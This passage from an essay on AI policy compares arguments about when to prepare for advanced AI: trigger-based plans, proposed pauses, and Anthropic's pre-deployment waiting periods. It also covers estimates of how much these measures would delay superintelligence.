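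The rest of Hanson's case depends heavily on his date. He accepts that people should start building a field if that will take roughly as long as the time left, but objects to starting ten or a thousand times too early. The case for saving money to spend later also depends on the date. At a 5% return after inflation, money grows about 130-fold in a century but only by 28% in five years. Someone who agrees with Hanson about 2150 therefore has good reason to save, while someone who accepts Alexander's dates gains little by waiting.

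His argument from ignorance has also weakened since 2019, because researchers can now test safeguards on AI systems that more than a billion people use. Some of this work may still prove useless if future systems differ too much from current ones. To deal with this, Karnofsky proposes releasing rough safety practices early and revising them repeatedly, as software companies do with their products. His main example is the "if-then commitment", a company's promise to take certain precautions if its models develop a certain ability. He admits that early versions will be vague and poorly justified, and suggests that critics pay more attention to how often companies improve them.

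Trying out a safeguard produces some of the knowledge that Hanson wants to wait for, so this is a good reply for problems that start small. It doesn't work for a disaster that nobody gets a second chance to prevent. Companies under commercial pressure could also weaken their commitments when they revise them.

Hanson accepted that early work would be necessary if advanced AI appeared suddenly in one place and nobody could influence it afterwards. He thought that unlikely, and expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. But such signs are useful only if they come early enough for institutions to prepare before the harm. Alexander gives a 50% chance to a "warning shot" before the point of no return. By "warning shot" he means an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks or the first weeks of COVID-19. Two years' warning could be enough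 to pass a law like California's, but not one like the EU's, unless fear made legislators act much faster.

Preparing too much can also do harm. Sarma and colleagues point out that badly designed rules can favour large companies over startups, obstruct defensive uses of AI and discourage research whose loss can't be measured. They recommend starting with investments that are useful no matter when AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, independent testing of AI systems and forums where countries can negotiate. Hanson's objection is much weaker against these investments than against detailed rules for a technology that doesn't exist.

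### Plans with triggers

Defence planners decide what to do if a war over Taiwan starts without first agreeing on how likely one is. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AI forecasts the same way, by preparing for several plausible scenarios and stating in advance which observations should make them reconsider. Their examples include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research.

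They don't want these triggers to set off a fixed response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and crossed other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, but no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. The right threshold is hard to specify beforehand, and people argue about what it means once AI has crossed it.

A trigger also has to come early enough to leave time to act. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that AI can now do 16-hour tasks, that this length doubles every four months, and that AI takes over AI research when it can do 2,000-hour tasks. In about nine months, AI would be able to do a two-week project (80 working hours), and it would take over AI research 19 months after that. A government that waits for the two-week project would have time for a law like California's, but not for anything that takes five years.

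The trigger for a five-year response would have to come fifteen doublings before the 2,000-hour threshold, at a task length of just under four minutes. GPT-4 had reached about that length by March 2023. If the assumptions in this example are right, governments should already have started their slowest responses, and triggers are useful mainly for the quick ones. Unemployment insurance can combine early preparation with a trigger, since a government can wait for job losses before paying out more money but has to build the payment system first.

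Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used to favour a similar approach. He writes that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly asked for policies that kept options open and prepared for a fast reaction later, such as transparency laws and collecting data on AI's effects on jobs. He no longer thinks these are enough. In June he called for mandatory testing and complained that policy, especially legislation, "moves very slowly", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

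Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that a plan is bad if it would fail were superintelligence to arrive in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case superintelligence doesn't arrive then. He has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, so he concludes that people need more time.

### Lengthening the window on purpose

In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Alexander wants the United States and China to monitor each other's data centres and limit training to an agreed pace, so that researchers can test each generation of AI thoroughly. He thinks negotiations would have a 15% chance of producing a well-designed pause if the United States opened them today.

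He also tries to estimate the risks of a pause. Over 30 years, he gives a 5% chance that humanity destroys itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through some kind of social decline. Together, these risks are almost as high as his 20% estimate of the risk that AI destroys humanity. He admits that he invented the numbers, but still thinks a long pause would probably be worth it and a pause of about five years obviously would be.

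A slowdown also takes time to prepare. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require American companies to slow down almost immediately. But Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Mowshowitz warns in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that if companies and governments don't prepare in advance, they will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods.

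In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because it would delay AI's benefits and because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop later ones. Anthropic is trying this with a 14-day wait.

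Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier milestones.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days) |
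| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because companies have to wait again after each new model. It is still short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two", but on these estimates his proposal would gain a few months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

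Anthropic has also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that no security incident prompted the decision. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company may extend the delay if it is unhappy with its progress in January, but it is continuing smaller-scale research.

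The AI Futures Project's model implies that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The AI Act, by comparison, took about 1,900 days. But the estimate covers only the window, and Anthropic is also trying to shorten the lead time by moving more than a hundred people to security, alignment and monitoring. If they finish a safeguard a month earlier as a result, that will add more usable time than the training delay.
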